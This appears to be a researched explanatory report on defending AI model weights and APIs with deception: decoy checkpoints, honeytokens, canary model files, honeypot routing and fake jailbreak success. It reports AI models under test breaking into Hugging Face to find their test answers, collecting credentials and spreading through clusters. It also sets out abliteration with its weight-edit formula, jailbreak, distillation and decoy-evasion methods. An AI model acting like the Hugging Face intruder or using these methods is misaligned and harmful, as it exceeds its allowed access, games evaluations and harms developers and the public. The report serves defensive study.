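# Using deception to defend AI model weights and APIs against adaptive attackers

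## What is being defended, and against whom?

Deception in computer security means giving an attacker false information on purpose. A defender plants a decoy, such as a fake file, password or server, among the real ones. An intruder who cannot tell the difference wastes time on the decoy or sets off an alarm by touching it. A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a server, that records what attackers do to it. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a key, that raises an alert when someone uses it. Defenders of ordinary networks have used all of these for decades. Companies that develop large AI models can use them to protect both the models and the online services through which outsiders use those models.

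A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what it does with any input. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, is still the usual starting point on the subject. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be recovered from them. The report put the cost of training at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the finished model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Once the weights are stolen, the developer's monitoring and usage rules no longer apply to the copy, and nobody can take it back.

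Weights are harder to guard because they have to be where people work with them. RAND lists five such places: the clusters that train the model, the research environment where staff modify and study it, the servers for the company's own use, the servers behind the public service, and sometimes the machines of a customer who runs the model on site. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights still sometimes end up on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects that to stop.

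### Losing the file and losing what it can do

Theft of the weights is the simpler loss to picture. Someone takes the file, and has the whole model.

The other loss happens through an endpoint, the network address (usually an API) to which users send their requests. The weights file stays where it is, and the attacker is a customer or poses as one. Some of these attackers want to misuse the model, for example to get help with a cyberattack, which its developer forbids. Others practise model extraction: they send the model questions in bulk and train their own model on the answers. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation, a standard technique that is often legitimate. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI worries that the new model can pick up the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards.

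In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). China's commerce ministry denied the accusation, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* The agencies also describe how the companies grade the answers they collect, so that they notice when a provider has tampered with them. That makes the companies adaptive attackers, meaning they change what they do in response to the defence they see or expect.

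Deception poses less risk to honest people when it protects stored weights than when it protects an API. No honest employee needs to open a fake weights file, so putting one on a storage server does almost no harm to honest people. At an API endpoint, attackers are mixed in with paying customers, and a customer who gets a false answer meant for an attacker has received a bad product. Detection has become good but isn't perfect. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers extract from its Claude models by about 90 to 99 percent, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At the scale of a public API, even that rate can wrongly flag many honest users.

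Those results are for barriers, and the better barriers work, the less defenders need deception. OpenAI similarly reports that in its own tests, automated attackers recovered a model's hidden reasoning 54.0 percent of the time under GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and 0.2 percent under GPT-6.2 Astra's. Still, RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, so attackers will probably keep trying.

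### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 2024 RAND report sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers in the OC category of the same number, and lists the minimum measures for each level. A system at SL4 also has every measure required at SL1 to SL3.

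| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Decoys among the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Honeypots |
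| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | High-quality, heavily monitored honeypots |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | None added; those of SL3 and SL4 remain |

Decoys thus first appear at SL3, the same level as insider threats. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens the files. RAND says most employees should not know which honeypots are in use or be able to find out. It also notes that honeypots are controversial and that many experts think they don't work. It gives no reasons for this doubt and no measurements of whether honeypots work, so it included them based on a judgement drawn from interviews, which is weak evidence that they help.

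At the endpoint, the same report has SL3 systems respond openly to a detected distillation attempt, either by telling the user they will not answer or by suspending the account. Two years later, the three US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Official advice has moved towards deception, at least for this kind of attack.

Later work has extended the framework. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five-step scheme to research know-how, which is harder to contain than a file because people also remember and discuss it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into a standard for AI data centres.

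The measurement of attackers in people and months is now the most outdated part. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's investigators recovered some 17,600 actions that the intruder took over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour.

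Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, and this matters for decoys. An intruder who tries everything is likely to touch a fake sooner or later. This one also collected cloud credentials and used its access to spread through several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a path like that is a natural place for a fake credential. But an alarm is worth only as much as the response to it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. (The break-in had run over a weekend.)

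### What deception is for

Defenders deceive with several aims, and it helps to keep them apart because a decoy that serves one can spoil another.

The simplest aim of deception is to detect attackers. RAND's fake weights file serves only this aim. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so any access is suspicious. A decoy can also delay a thief, because copying a terabyte of worthless numbers takes as long as copying a terabyte of real weights, and the thief may discover the fake only after trying to run it. Misleading attackers is more ambitious, since the defender wants them to come away with something false and act on it. The agencies' advice on altering answers serves this aim, because a distiller who trains on altered answers gets a worse model for the same money. A defender may also want to learn about intruders, and so keep them busy inside a honeypot to see which tools they use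 and what they are looking for. Finally, a defender may hope to deter people who have not attacked yet.

If an alarm leads to the intruder's immediate removal, the defender can't learn any more from watching them. Deterrence also conflicts with trapping, because potential attackers must know, or at least suspect, that there are traps, but a trap catches only someone who doesn't recognise it. A defender can partly get around this by announcing that decoys exist while hiding which things are decoys. Under RAND's SL3, a company does roughly this with monitoring. It tells employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, expressly as a deterrent, but keeps the honeypots secret.

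Deception does not replace access control, which decides who may reach the weights, or encryption, which makes a copied file useless without its key. The controls for deployed weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* are all of these kinds: restricted roles, secure servers, and encrypted storage and transfer. RAND's 2024 report also recommends independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. A decoy could not count as one of those layers because it stops nobody on its own. It is useful when a barrier has already failed or when the thief is an employee with authorized access.

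A deeper difference is that a defender can often calculate how strong a barrier is without knowing what the attacker believes. For instance, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take at most one gigabyte a month out of the environment that holds the weights. At that rate, a lone thief would need a thousand months to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, and fifty conspirators would need twenty months. (RAND advises a wide margin, because a compressed or partial copy might be good enough.) A decoy's effect depends on what the attacker thinks it is, so no such calculation exists for decoys, and analyzing deception requires some game theory.

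### A small game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player.

Suppose a developer keeps the real weights on one of two servers and a fake copy on the other. An intruder can break into only one server, and once inside either copies the files or leaves. The payoffs in this example are invented. Copying the real weights is worth 10 to the intruder and −10 to the developer. Copying the fake is worth −6 to the intruder, because it sets off the alarm and wastes months of preparation, and 3 to the developer. Leaving is worth 0 to both.

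If the developer always puts the real weights on the faster server and the intruder knows it, the intruder's *best response*, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does, is to break in there for a payoff of 10. So the developer should toss a coin to decide which server gets the real weights. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is a *mixed strategy*, and it protects the developer even from an intruder who knows about the coin, provided the intruder doesn't see how it landed. (A game in which one side fixes its strategy first and the other observes it and responds is called a Stackelberg game.) The intruder must now go by an *expected payoff*, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

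½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2

This is much worse than 10 but still better than leaving, so the intruder copies the files. The developer's expected payoff is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 3 = −3.5.

Now the developer adds a third server with a second fake, and places the real weights at random among the three.

⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (−6) ≈ −0.67

The intruder does better to leave, and the developer loses nothing. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the files are real, the intruder gains on average from copying only when 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above 3/8. Adding the second fake lowered *p* from 1/2 to 1/3, just below 3/8.

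Intruders can look before they copy, however. Say that this one checks whether the server shows signs of recent customer traffic, and that the real server passes the check 90 percent of the time and a fake 30 percent. *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability that the files are real. Take the old probability, multiply it by the chance of seeing this evidence if they are real, and divide by the overall chance of seeing the evidence. For a server that passes:

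(⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.3) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

That is well above 3/8, so the intruder goes ahead, with an expected payoff from copying of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6. If the server fails the check, the probability drops to about 0.07 and the intruder leaves. Half of all servers pass, so the intruder's expected payoff before breaking in is 1.8. Without the check, the raid was not worth making.

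The developer can respond with better fakes, which don't have to be perfect. Once a fake passes more than 75 percent of the time, a pass no longer raises *p* above 3/8, so the intruder again chooses to leave. More fakes won't help against an insider who already knows which server is real, because *p* is already 1. This is a good reason for RAND's rule that most employees should not know about the honeypots.

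## How can decoys protect stored model weights?

A thief has to find a way to the weights, copy them, and run them somewhere else. A defender can plant a decoy at each step, and the earlier the thief touches one, the more of the loss the defender can still prevent.

### Fake credentials beside the weights

Fake credentials are the cheapest decoys. The defender creates a cloud account key that opens nothing and leaves it where an intruder would look for real ones. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting the key in an old-looking backup of the file that holds someone's Amazon keys, or in a note in a storage bucket (a cloud folder) that lists it as an administrator's. When someone tries the key, Amazon's logs record the attempt, and Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, alerts the defender. In a store of model weights, the defender could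 write in the note that the key unlocks the newest checkpoint (the latest saved copy of the weights).

This alarm goes off only if the intruder uses the key. A backup program can therefore copy the file every night without causing trouble, but an intruder who has found a better way in doesn't need the key at all. In *Optional Traps* (2026), an AI agent found a genuine key on the system it was attacking and ignored every decoy beside it. (This is only an anecdote, with one session for each of two decoy set-ups.)

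Alerts also take time to arrive, 2 to 30 minutes for Amazon keys according to Zeltser. In half an hour, an intruder working at the pace of the AI at Hugging Face could take another 80 actions. A terabyte of weights can leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under 14 minutes. Fake credentials therefore work much better alongside a limit on how fast data can leave. Anthropic described early versions of such limits in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which aim to stop most thieves but not states that target the company specifically. It hoped to lower the rate until copying the weights undetected became very difficult, even for someone who had compromised its systems in other ways.

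### Decoy checkpoints

RAND's fake weights file sets off an alarm when someone accesses it. This is easy to do in cloud storage, which can log every request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a bucket named like a finance archive and filled with fake keys and a fake database backup. Public access is blocked, so anyone who reads the bucket has to use a login, which the log records. The alert comes from the storage service, so it works no matter what the thief does with the files afterwards. A developer could fill a similar bucket with fake checkpoints.

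RAND and the designers of this bucket disagree about who should be able to reach a decoy. RAND wants a decoy server that no employee can access, so employees can't set off the alarm by accident. The bucket's designers put it in the same account as the company's real data because they expect thieves with stolen logins, who might never reach RAND's server.

Neither design detects an attacker who never looks through the stored checkpoints. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model, found unencrypted weights there, and only has to send them out over the network. That attacker has no reason to open a folder of checkpoints.

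For a thief who does browse, everything depends on how well the fakes pass for real. Suppose a store holds 3 real checkpoints and 9 decoys, and an intruder who can't tell them apart opens two. The chance that both are real is

3/12 × 2/11 = 1/22

or about 4.5 percent. Now suppose that the intruder can recognise and discard each decoy with probability 0.9 before opening anything, and never discards a real checkpoint by mistake. If *d* decoys remain, the chance of picking two real files is 6 / ((3 + *d*)(2 + *d*)). That is 1 when no decoys remain, 0.5 when one remains, 0.3 when two remain, and about 0.19 on average when three or more remain. Weighting each of these by how likely it is gives

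0.387 × 1 + 0.387 × 0.5 + 0.172 × 0.3 + 0.053 × 0.19 ≈ 0.64

An intruder who can discard each decoy with probability 0.9 avoids all nine about 64 percent of the time. To leave nine undiscarded on average, the developer would need to plant ninety. Making the decoys more convincing works better. If the intruder could discard each one with probability only 0.5, the original nine would cut the chance of avoiding them all to about 15 percent. An intruder who copies the whole store sets off the alarm however good they are at spotting fakes.

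An intruder can usually see a file's name, size and date without opening it. They may learn more from the scripts that deploy a model, which refer to the real checkpoint and not to the decoys unless the defender plants false references too. Once the thief has the file, they can test it by running it on a few questions and comparing the answers with those from the developer's public API. A file of random numbers fails this test at once. An older, weaker model of the same size would take longer to detect, but it would also give the thief something of value.

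### Model files that send an alert when loaded

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* embeds an alert in the model file that can trigger after the file leaves the organization. The method has four steps.

1. The defender asks Thinkst for a hostname, an internet name that nobody else uses, and records which file it belongs to.
2. A script adds a short piece of code to the model file. The code looks up the hostname whenever someone loads the model, which otherwise works as before.
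3. The defender puts the file in a storage bucket or private repository where authorized users are unlikely to go.
4. A thief downloads the file and loads it. The code runs, the thief's computer looks up the hostname in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and Thinkst sees the request and alerts the defender.

The second step works only because of a weakness in Pickle, the format in which Python programs commonly save objects. A Pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. Attackers use this to hide malware in models, and NVIDIA's engineers asked whether defenders could use it too. The method can't work with Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, because it holds only numbers and a description of them, with no place for code. NVIDIA says safer formats are preferable and presents canaries as an option for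 organisations that still have reasons to use Pickle.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) found that only 6.6 percent of models had adopted safetensors. But *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many of the best models now come in that format by default. Those are the models most worth stealing, and a single Pickle file would look odd in a store full of safetensors files.

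The software that loads models has also become more secure. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that from version 2.6 the default loader of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, would no longer run arbitrary code in Pickle files. One reason it gave was that an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged a large training cluster through code hidden in checkpoints. The same change stops NVIDIA's canary from working unless the thief turns the protection off. Some other formats have a similar weakness. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that Keras files can run code if the user disables safe mode, but a defender can't count on a thief doing that.

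Even a careless loader won't trigger the alert on a computer with no internet connection, because the alert is a DNS request. A thief can copy the file to an isolated machine, load it there, and search it for hidden code. Anyone capable of stealing a frontier model will probably think of this. The canary is more likely to catch an employee who tries out a file on a laptop, or an automated attacker that loads whatever it finds.

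### Why alarms from decoys are rarely false

Suppose staff and their programs open a company's real checkpoints 10,000 times a month, and a monitoring system wrongly flags one opening in a thousand. That makes 120 false alarms a year. If the system also catches one thief that year, only one alarm in 121 is genuine, and the people on call may have stopped taking alarms seriously. Staff and their programs have no reason to open a decoy, so it produces none of those 120 false alarms. If one employee opens it by mistake that year and the thief opens it too, half of its alarms are genuine.

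The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built its guidance on decoys around this advantage. It published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response* on 16 September 2026, and *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) describes this as the agency's first guidance on the subject. CISA assumes that some intruders will get in, often with stolen logins and the network's own tools, which ordinary monitoring has trouble telling from normal work. The guidance is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA wrote it as an introduction for small and medium-sized organisations and rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high.

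One of its examples is a fake spreadsheet called Project_Metrics.xlsx on a shared drive that triggers an alert if anyone touches it. A fake checkpoint works the same way. According to Help Net Security's *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (2026), CISA wants each tripwire to reflect a real threat, stand apart from normal behaviour, appear in the organisation's existing monitoring, and have a clear response plan. It also warns that a decoy must not give an attacker a route to real systems, and that the list of decoys should stay off the production network. In the example of the twelve checkpoints, an intruder who found that list would escape detection every time.

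Legitimate software can set off false alarms by reading decoys. A backup program that reads the fake checkpoint every night causes 365 false alarms a year, and virus scanners and tools that check files for damage can cause them too. Ignoring the backup program's account would prevent its false alarms, but an intruder who stole that account could then read every decoy without being noticed. This risk is realistic because backups are themselves a target. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* reports that in CISA's case study of a water utility, one of the gaps in the utility's defences was the theft of its cloud backups.

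An alarm that goes off only when a canary model is loaded or a fake key is used avoids some false alarms, because copying the files doesn't trigger it. However, a scanner that tries every key it finds would still cause an alert. Zeltser considers fake web links the noisiest honeytokens, because people click on them and automated tools fetch any address they find.

Curious employees may also open decoys. NVIDIA's sample code names the canary super_secret_model.pkl, which would tempt many honest engineers to look inside. A duller name would tempt fewer of them, but perhaps fewer thieves as well. When an employee does open a decoy, the alert shows that someone accessed a file they had no work reason to open, but only talking to them can establish whether it was theft.

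### Models that work badly when stolen

All of these decoys depend on someone responding to an alarm. Another approach is to make the stolen model less useful, usually by locking it. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), an image classifier works properly only if the user first scrambles each image with a secret key. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) reports 90.46 percent accuracy with the key and 11.41 percent on ordinary images. Such a lock is a barrier rather than a deception, because a thief would quickly notice the low accuracy and know to look for the key.

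Locks can help protect weights that an attacker copies from a running server, which decoy files don't cover. *LLA* (2025) describes a lock for generative models that shuffles values inside the network and keeps the key in the chip that runs it, so copied weights would work poorly on any other hardware. But later training can weaken locks, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out, and the remedy it proposes does not yet extend to large language models.

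Some designs work only against thieves who want to change the model. *MimosaNet* (2019) adds "deceptive neurons" whose effects cancel out until someone alters the weights, and then accuracy drops. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) makes a model hard to retrain but leaves it easy to run. Neither hinders a thief who runs the stolen copy unchanged.

With honey encryption, a wrong key produces a believable message instead of the gibberish that ordinary encryption would give, so someone who guesses keys can't tell when they have guessed right. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) explains that this requires an accurate statistical description of real messages, which is hard to build for complicated data. Model weights would be an extreme case, because every wrong key would have to produce a working but worse model, and the thief could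 test each one by running it.

A developer could also hide a model's abilities until the prompt contains a password, but Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that a few correct demonstrations are enough to unlock such a model. *Fool's Gold* instead describes a defence in which the model behaves normally until someone removes its refusals, and then answers dangerous requests confidently but with a serious mistake. Russinovich designed this defence for models whose weights are public, but a thief might well remove the refusals from a stolen model too.

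The change in question is known as abliteration. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages its internal activity for each group, and takes the difference. Scaled to length one, this is a direction *r* that largely controls refusal. The attacker then edits each weight matrix *W* that writes to the model's internal state:

*W* ← *W* − *r* *r*ᵀ*W*

The output of *W* no longer has any component along *r*, and the model mostly stops refusing. The edit takes minutes on consumer hardware.

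Russinovich trains the model while simulating this edit. The model learns to get one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature, and leave the rest of the answer intact when it is edited. The training also preserves the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers. To check that the simulation matters, Russinovich taught a model to produce a harmless marker phrase in the same way. It produced the marker 0.55 percent of the time before the edit and 99.98 percent after it. With ordinary training, the figures were 78.31 and 0.14 percent.

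Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the criteria set in advance. After the edit, another AI model judged that 51 to 90 percent of these models' answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests had a fatal flaw. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for edited models without the defence. Russinovich also tried what a determined attacker might do next. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-14B, one of the best-defended models, except where it names another model.

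| What the attacker does | What happened |
|---|---|
| Samples four answers and picks the most trustworthy, with no way to check facts | At most 18% of the chosen answers had no fatal flaw |
| Samples 64 answers and takes a vote on each detail | A fully usable procedure for 8.3% of 24 prompts, but 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B |
| Takes the same vote, and can check whether any proposed detail is right | A fully correct procedure for 41.7% of prompts |
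| Retrains the model on harmless scientific data | Fatal flaws fell from 83% to 42%, but the share of correct details stayed near 16% |
| Retrains it on another uncensored model's answers | Fatal flaws fell to 30%, and correct details rose from 16% to 38% |
| Leaves the weights alone and uses jailbreak prompts | The model refused 1.7% of the time, and its answers were no more flawed than the original's |

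The result in the last row is the most damaging for a developer worried about theft. A thief with a private copy can try unlimited jailbreaks unobserved, without ever making the edit that triggers the false answers. A thief who also finds a version of the model from before this training can use that instead, so the developer would have to guard it separately. The defence leaves ordinary abilities largely intact, so someone who stole the model to write software or sell a service would lose very little. Wrong answers about dangerous chemicals can also be unsafe. An audit found that 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

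### What developers disclose

There is little public evidence that frontier developers use decoy weights, though Anthropic has said that it uses deception. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, lists "laying traps for potential attackers" among the measures that protect weights. Anthropic's list of updates shows that the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Its report on its ASL-3 safeguards says that honeypots help it identify threats. The report doesn't say whether any of the honeypots contain fake weights, or whether they have ever caught anyone.

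The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarises six measures that OpenAI set out for protecting weights. They include trusted hardware, isolated networks and AI for cyber defence, but not decoys. OpenAI later announced more isolated test environments, restrictions on internet access and tighter control over who can reach the weights, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

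None of this shows that decoy weights are rare, since a company that hides fakes among its checkpoints has a good reason not to describe them publicly.

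## How can an API deceive the people attacking it?

To deceive attackers at an endpoint, a provider must guess within seconds which requests come from them and answer those requests with something other than the normal response. If the fake is unconvincing, the attacker will know to change accounts and try again.

### HoneyRoute

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a gateway that sends ordinary requests to the real model and suspicious ones to a honeypot. Users reach the honeypot through the same address and are meant to mistake it for the real model.

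The router decides which requests the gateway diverts. A small language model turns each request into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Seven small classifiers then score the request, each for one kind of attack, such as prompt injection or malicious code. The gateway diverts the request if any classifier's score reaches that classifier's threshold. Training never changes the language model, so covering a new kind of attack only requires training one more classifier, which takes minutes.

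On 103 test requests, 61 of them malicious, the router had a recall of 91.8 percent (the share of attacks it caught) and a precision of 90.3 percent (the share of diverted requests that were attacks). It added a median delay of 38 milliseconds. A much larger model that read every request made no mistakes on the same test but took 14.8 seconds per request. On a larger set of 1,103 requests, the router's recall rose to 98.0 percent and its precision fell to 82.0 percent, with a delay of 48 milliseconds. Llama Guard 4, an openly available safety filter, had lower recall on this set (92.2 percent) but higher precision (96.7 percent).

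The larger set had about 600 attacks and 520 honest requests, so at 82 percent precision the router must have diverted around 130 of the honest ones, or a quarter. On the smaller set it diverted 6 of 42 honest requests. Jin also reports no false positives at 95 percent recall, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Catching more attacks means lowering the threshold, and a lower threshold can't flag fewer honest requests.

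It was harder to fool the router than to overload it with honest questions. In one test, an automated attacker that could see the router's scores rewrote each of 40 attacks over four rounds, keeping the lowest-scoring version from each round. Only one of the 40 attacks scored below the threshold. An attacker at a real endpoint wouldn't see the scores, but could try to work out from the answers which requests had been diverted.

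### Can the attacker tell which model is answering?

HoneyRoute has two kinds of honeypot. The scripted kind gives canned answers without a model of its own, imitates the real service's error messages and rate limits, and plants bait such as a fake credential. It costs almost nothing to run, so it is suited to handling attackers who flood a service with requests. The trained kind is a separate model from the same family as the real one. It records the whole conversation and plants no bait.

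Diversion worked well against floods. Jin sent 150 flooding requests and 100 ordinary ones at once, and the gateway diverted every flooding request to the honeypot. The real model's combined input and output fell from 708,077 tokens to 15,351. The gateway also diverted seven of the ordinary requests.

Bait makes an attacker easier to trace, since a fake credential that turns up later identifies the conversation it came from. The bait also makes the answers look less like the real model's. To measure this, Jin sent 300 benign requests to the honeypots and had another AI model judge whether each answer meant the same as the real model's. The judge could not decide every case, so the totals differ.

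| What the honeypot does | Answers that matched the real model's |
|---|---|
| Trained replica, no bait | 264 of 284 (93%) |
| Replica, with naturally worded bait when a request looks suspicious | 224 of 252 (89%) |
| Replica, with an obvious fake credential after every answer | 19 of 249 (8%) |

The 8 percent is partly due to the order in which the judge saw the answers. Swapping the two answers in the judge's prompt raised agreement to 80 percent, but only lowered the figure for selective bait from 89 to 85. The baited versions in this test were the replica's answers with a credential added, not the scripted honeypot's canned answers.

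Selective bait appeared in 25 of 30 attack conversations, but also in answers to 116 of the 300 benign requests. A stricter threshold reduced how often bait appeared in benign answers, but also how often it appeared in attack conversations.

Nobody tested whether an attacker would notice the switch. The results that Jin lists under that question measure only agreement on benign requests. An attacker who suspected a switch would instead ask something that only the best model can solve, or send the same question from a second account and compare the answers. Jin's replica had 9 billion parameters and the real model had 8 billion, so there was little difference in ability for an attacker to detect. A frontier developer would want a replica that is much cheaper to run than its flagship, and hard questions would soon expose it.

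The nearest evidence comes from web applications. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) diverted AI attackers to an isolated copy of the application they were attacking. One attacker, ARTEX, broke into the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without the defence and in none of 31 valid runs with it. It reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those, the same report correctly identified something else as a decoy, so an attacker can recognise one fake and still believe another. However, a web application is easier to copy exactly than a frontier model.

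A faithful replica is also a poor defence against distillation. An attacker who trains on its answers loses little, because they match the real model's 93 percent of the time. The trained honeypot doesn't alter its answers, so a diverted user who wants help with a cyberattack is stopped only if the replica refuses. HoneyRoute's threat model includes extraction, but Jin ran no dedicated experiments on it.

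### Attacks spread over a conversation

Some attackers begin with harmless questions and approach the forbidden one gradually, so that no single message looks bad enough to divert. HoneyRoute's session tracker looks for this pattern. In the attacks, average *s*/*τ* rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.51 on the fifth, while in benign conversations it stayed flat. This trend separated the two groups, whereas adding up suspicion over the conversation flagged 97 percent of benign conversations, because many of them stayed just below the threshold throughout.

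A rule based on the trend and the current score caught all 35 attacks in a fresh test and wrongly flagged 2 of 25 benign conversations. It also caught 42 of 43 attacks written by an AI model that was told to escalate slowly or retreat occasionally. An AI model also wrote the benign conversations, and real customers may be less steady.

The last component, a retraining loop, records the attacker's tactics, target and style from each trapped conversation and uses these records to train the next version of the router. A new version goes live only if it meets minimum accuracy standards. The records can also help connect attacks from different accounts. Given one request from a disguised attacker, the system identified the correct campaign 57 percent of the time when there were 30 to choose from, and 25 percent of the time when there were 150.

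The loop's one measured improvement was for honest users. The router had been diverting 9 of 30 legitimate questions about defending computer systems. After Jin trained an extra classifier on 37 similar questions and 40 attacks, it diverted only one. Improvement against attackers is harder to get this way, because the honeypot records only the attacks that the router already caught. An attack that gets through leaves no trapped conversation to learn from. (Attackers could also feed the loop misleading examples on purpose.)

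### Fake success for jailbreakers

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets past a model's safeguards. Automated jailbreakers work by trial and error. One model writes the prompts and a second checks whether the answers are harmful. Refusals help the attacker because the first model uses each one to write a better prompt.

ProAct, the system in Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, takes that feedback away. When the protected model refuses, another model writes an answer that looks like a successful jailbreak and contains nothing harmful. It might be a block of coded text that decodes to something innocuous. Let *J*(*r*) be 1 if the attacker's checker accepts answer *r* as harmful and 0 if not, and let *G*(*r*) be 1 if *r* really is harmful. The defender wants an *r* that makes

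*J*(*r*) × (1 − *G*(*r*)) = 1

which happens only when the checker is fooled and the answer is safe. The defender can't see the attacker's checker, so it uses its own as a stand-in and rewrites the answer until that one is fooled. The writer of the fake sees only a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce something dangerous by accident.

ProAct's fake answers worked best against simple attackers. On one benchmark, the success rate of PAIR, an early automated jailbreaker, fell from 57 to 3 percent against the model Qwen2.5-7B. X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations, did better. Its success rate fell from 54 to 29 percent against GPT-5-mini on the same benchmark, and from 97 to 78 percent against Qwen2.5-7B on another. ProAct was most useful together with a filter that checks the model's output. With the filter alone, X-Teaming succeeded 8 to 26 percent of the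 time across four benchmarks, and adding ProAct reduced this to 0 to 2 percent. With fake answers, the filter may need to catch an attacker only once instead of at every attempt, because the attacker then stops.

That advantage disappears if the attacker doesn't stop. All the attackers in these tests stopped as soon as their checker reported success, and by default their checkers ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the same model the defence used to rehearse. An adaptive attacker could use a stronger checker, decode the text, or treat the first success as provisional and keep going. A person who wanted to use the answer would quickly find out that it was useless. Fake success is therefore a defence against low-effort automated searches. It is still worth having because a lot of jailbreaking is done this way.

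*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the attacker busy. It uses four AI agents: one delays and answers vaguely, one gives replies that suggest the attack is progressing, one records the attacker's tactics, and one coordinates the others. Across 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 5.7 percent with GPT-4 to 14.0 percent with Llama 3.1. With the best competing defence for each model, it ranged from 11.4 to 26.4 percent.

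The system "misled" attackers in 53 to 67 percent of conversations, against 24 to 32 percent for the best alternatives. These figures count conversations in which AI judges gave at least one answer a score of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. They don't measure what attackers believed. Li and colleagues also count the tokens that attackers use up as a gain for the defender. But the provider has to pay for several agents to generate many of those tokens, and an attacker on a stolen account pays for none of them. All four models tested are now several generations old.

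A milder form of deception is to use a question to draw out a suspected attacker's intent. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) follows the model's safe answer with a question meant to tempt attackers into being more explicit. Honest users can answer it or ignore it. In a small preliminary test, the system stopped 98 percent of attacks, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4o's own safeguards. The test included no benign conversations, so it did not measure how often the system would block honest users.

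### Spoiling a copy's training

A jailbreaker may need only one good answer, but a distiller needs many thousands and can discard some. A defence against distillation therefore has to spoil answers in bulk or in ways that are hard to see.

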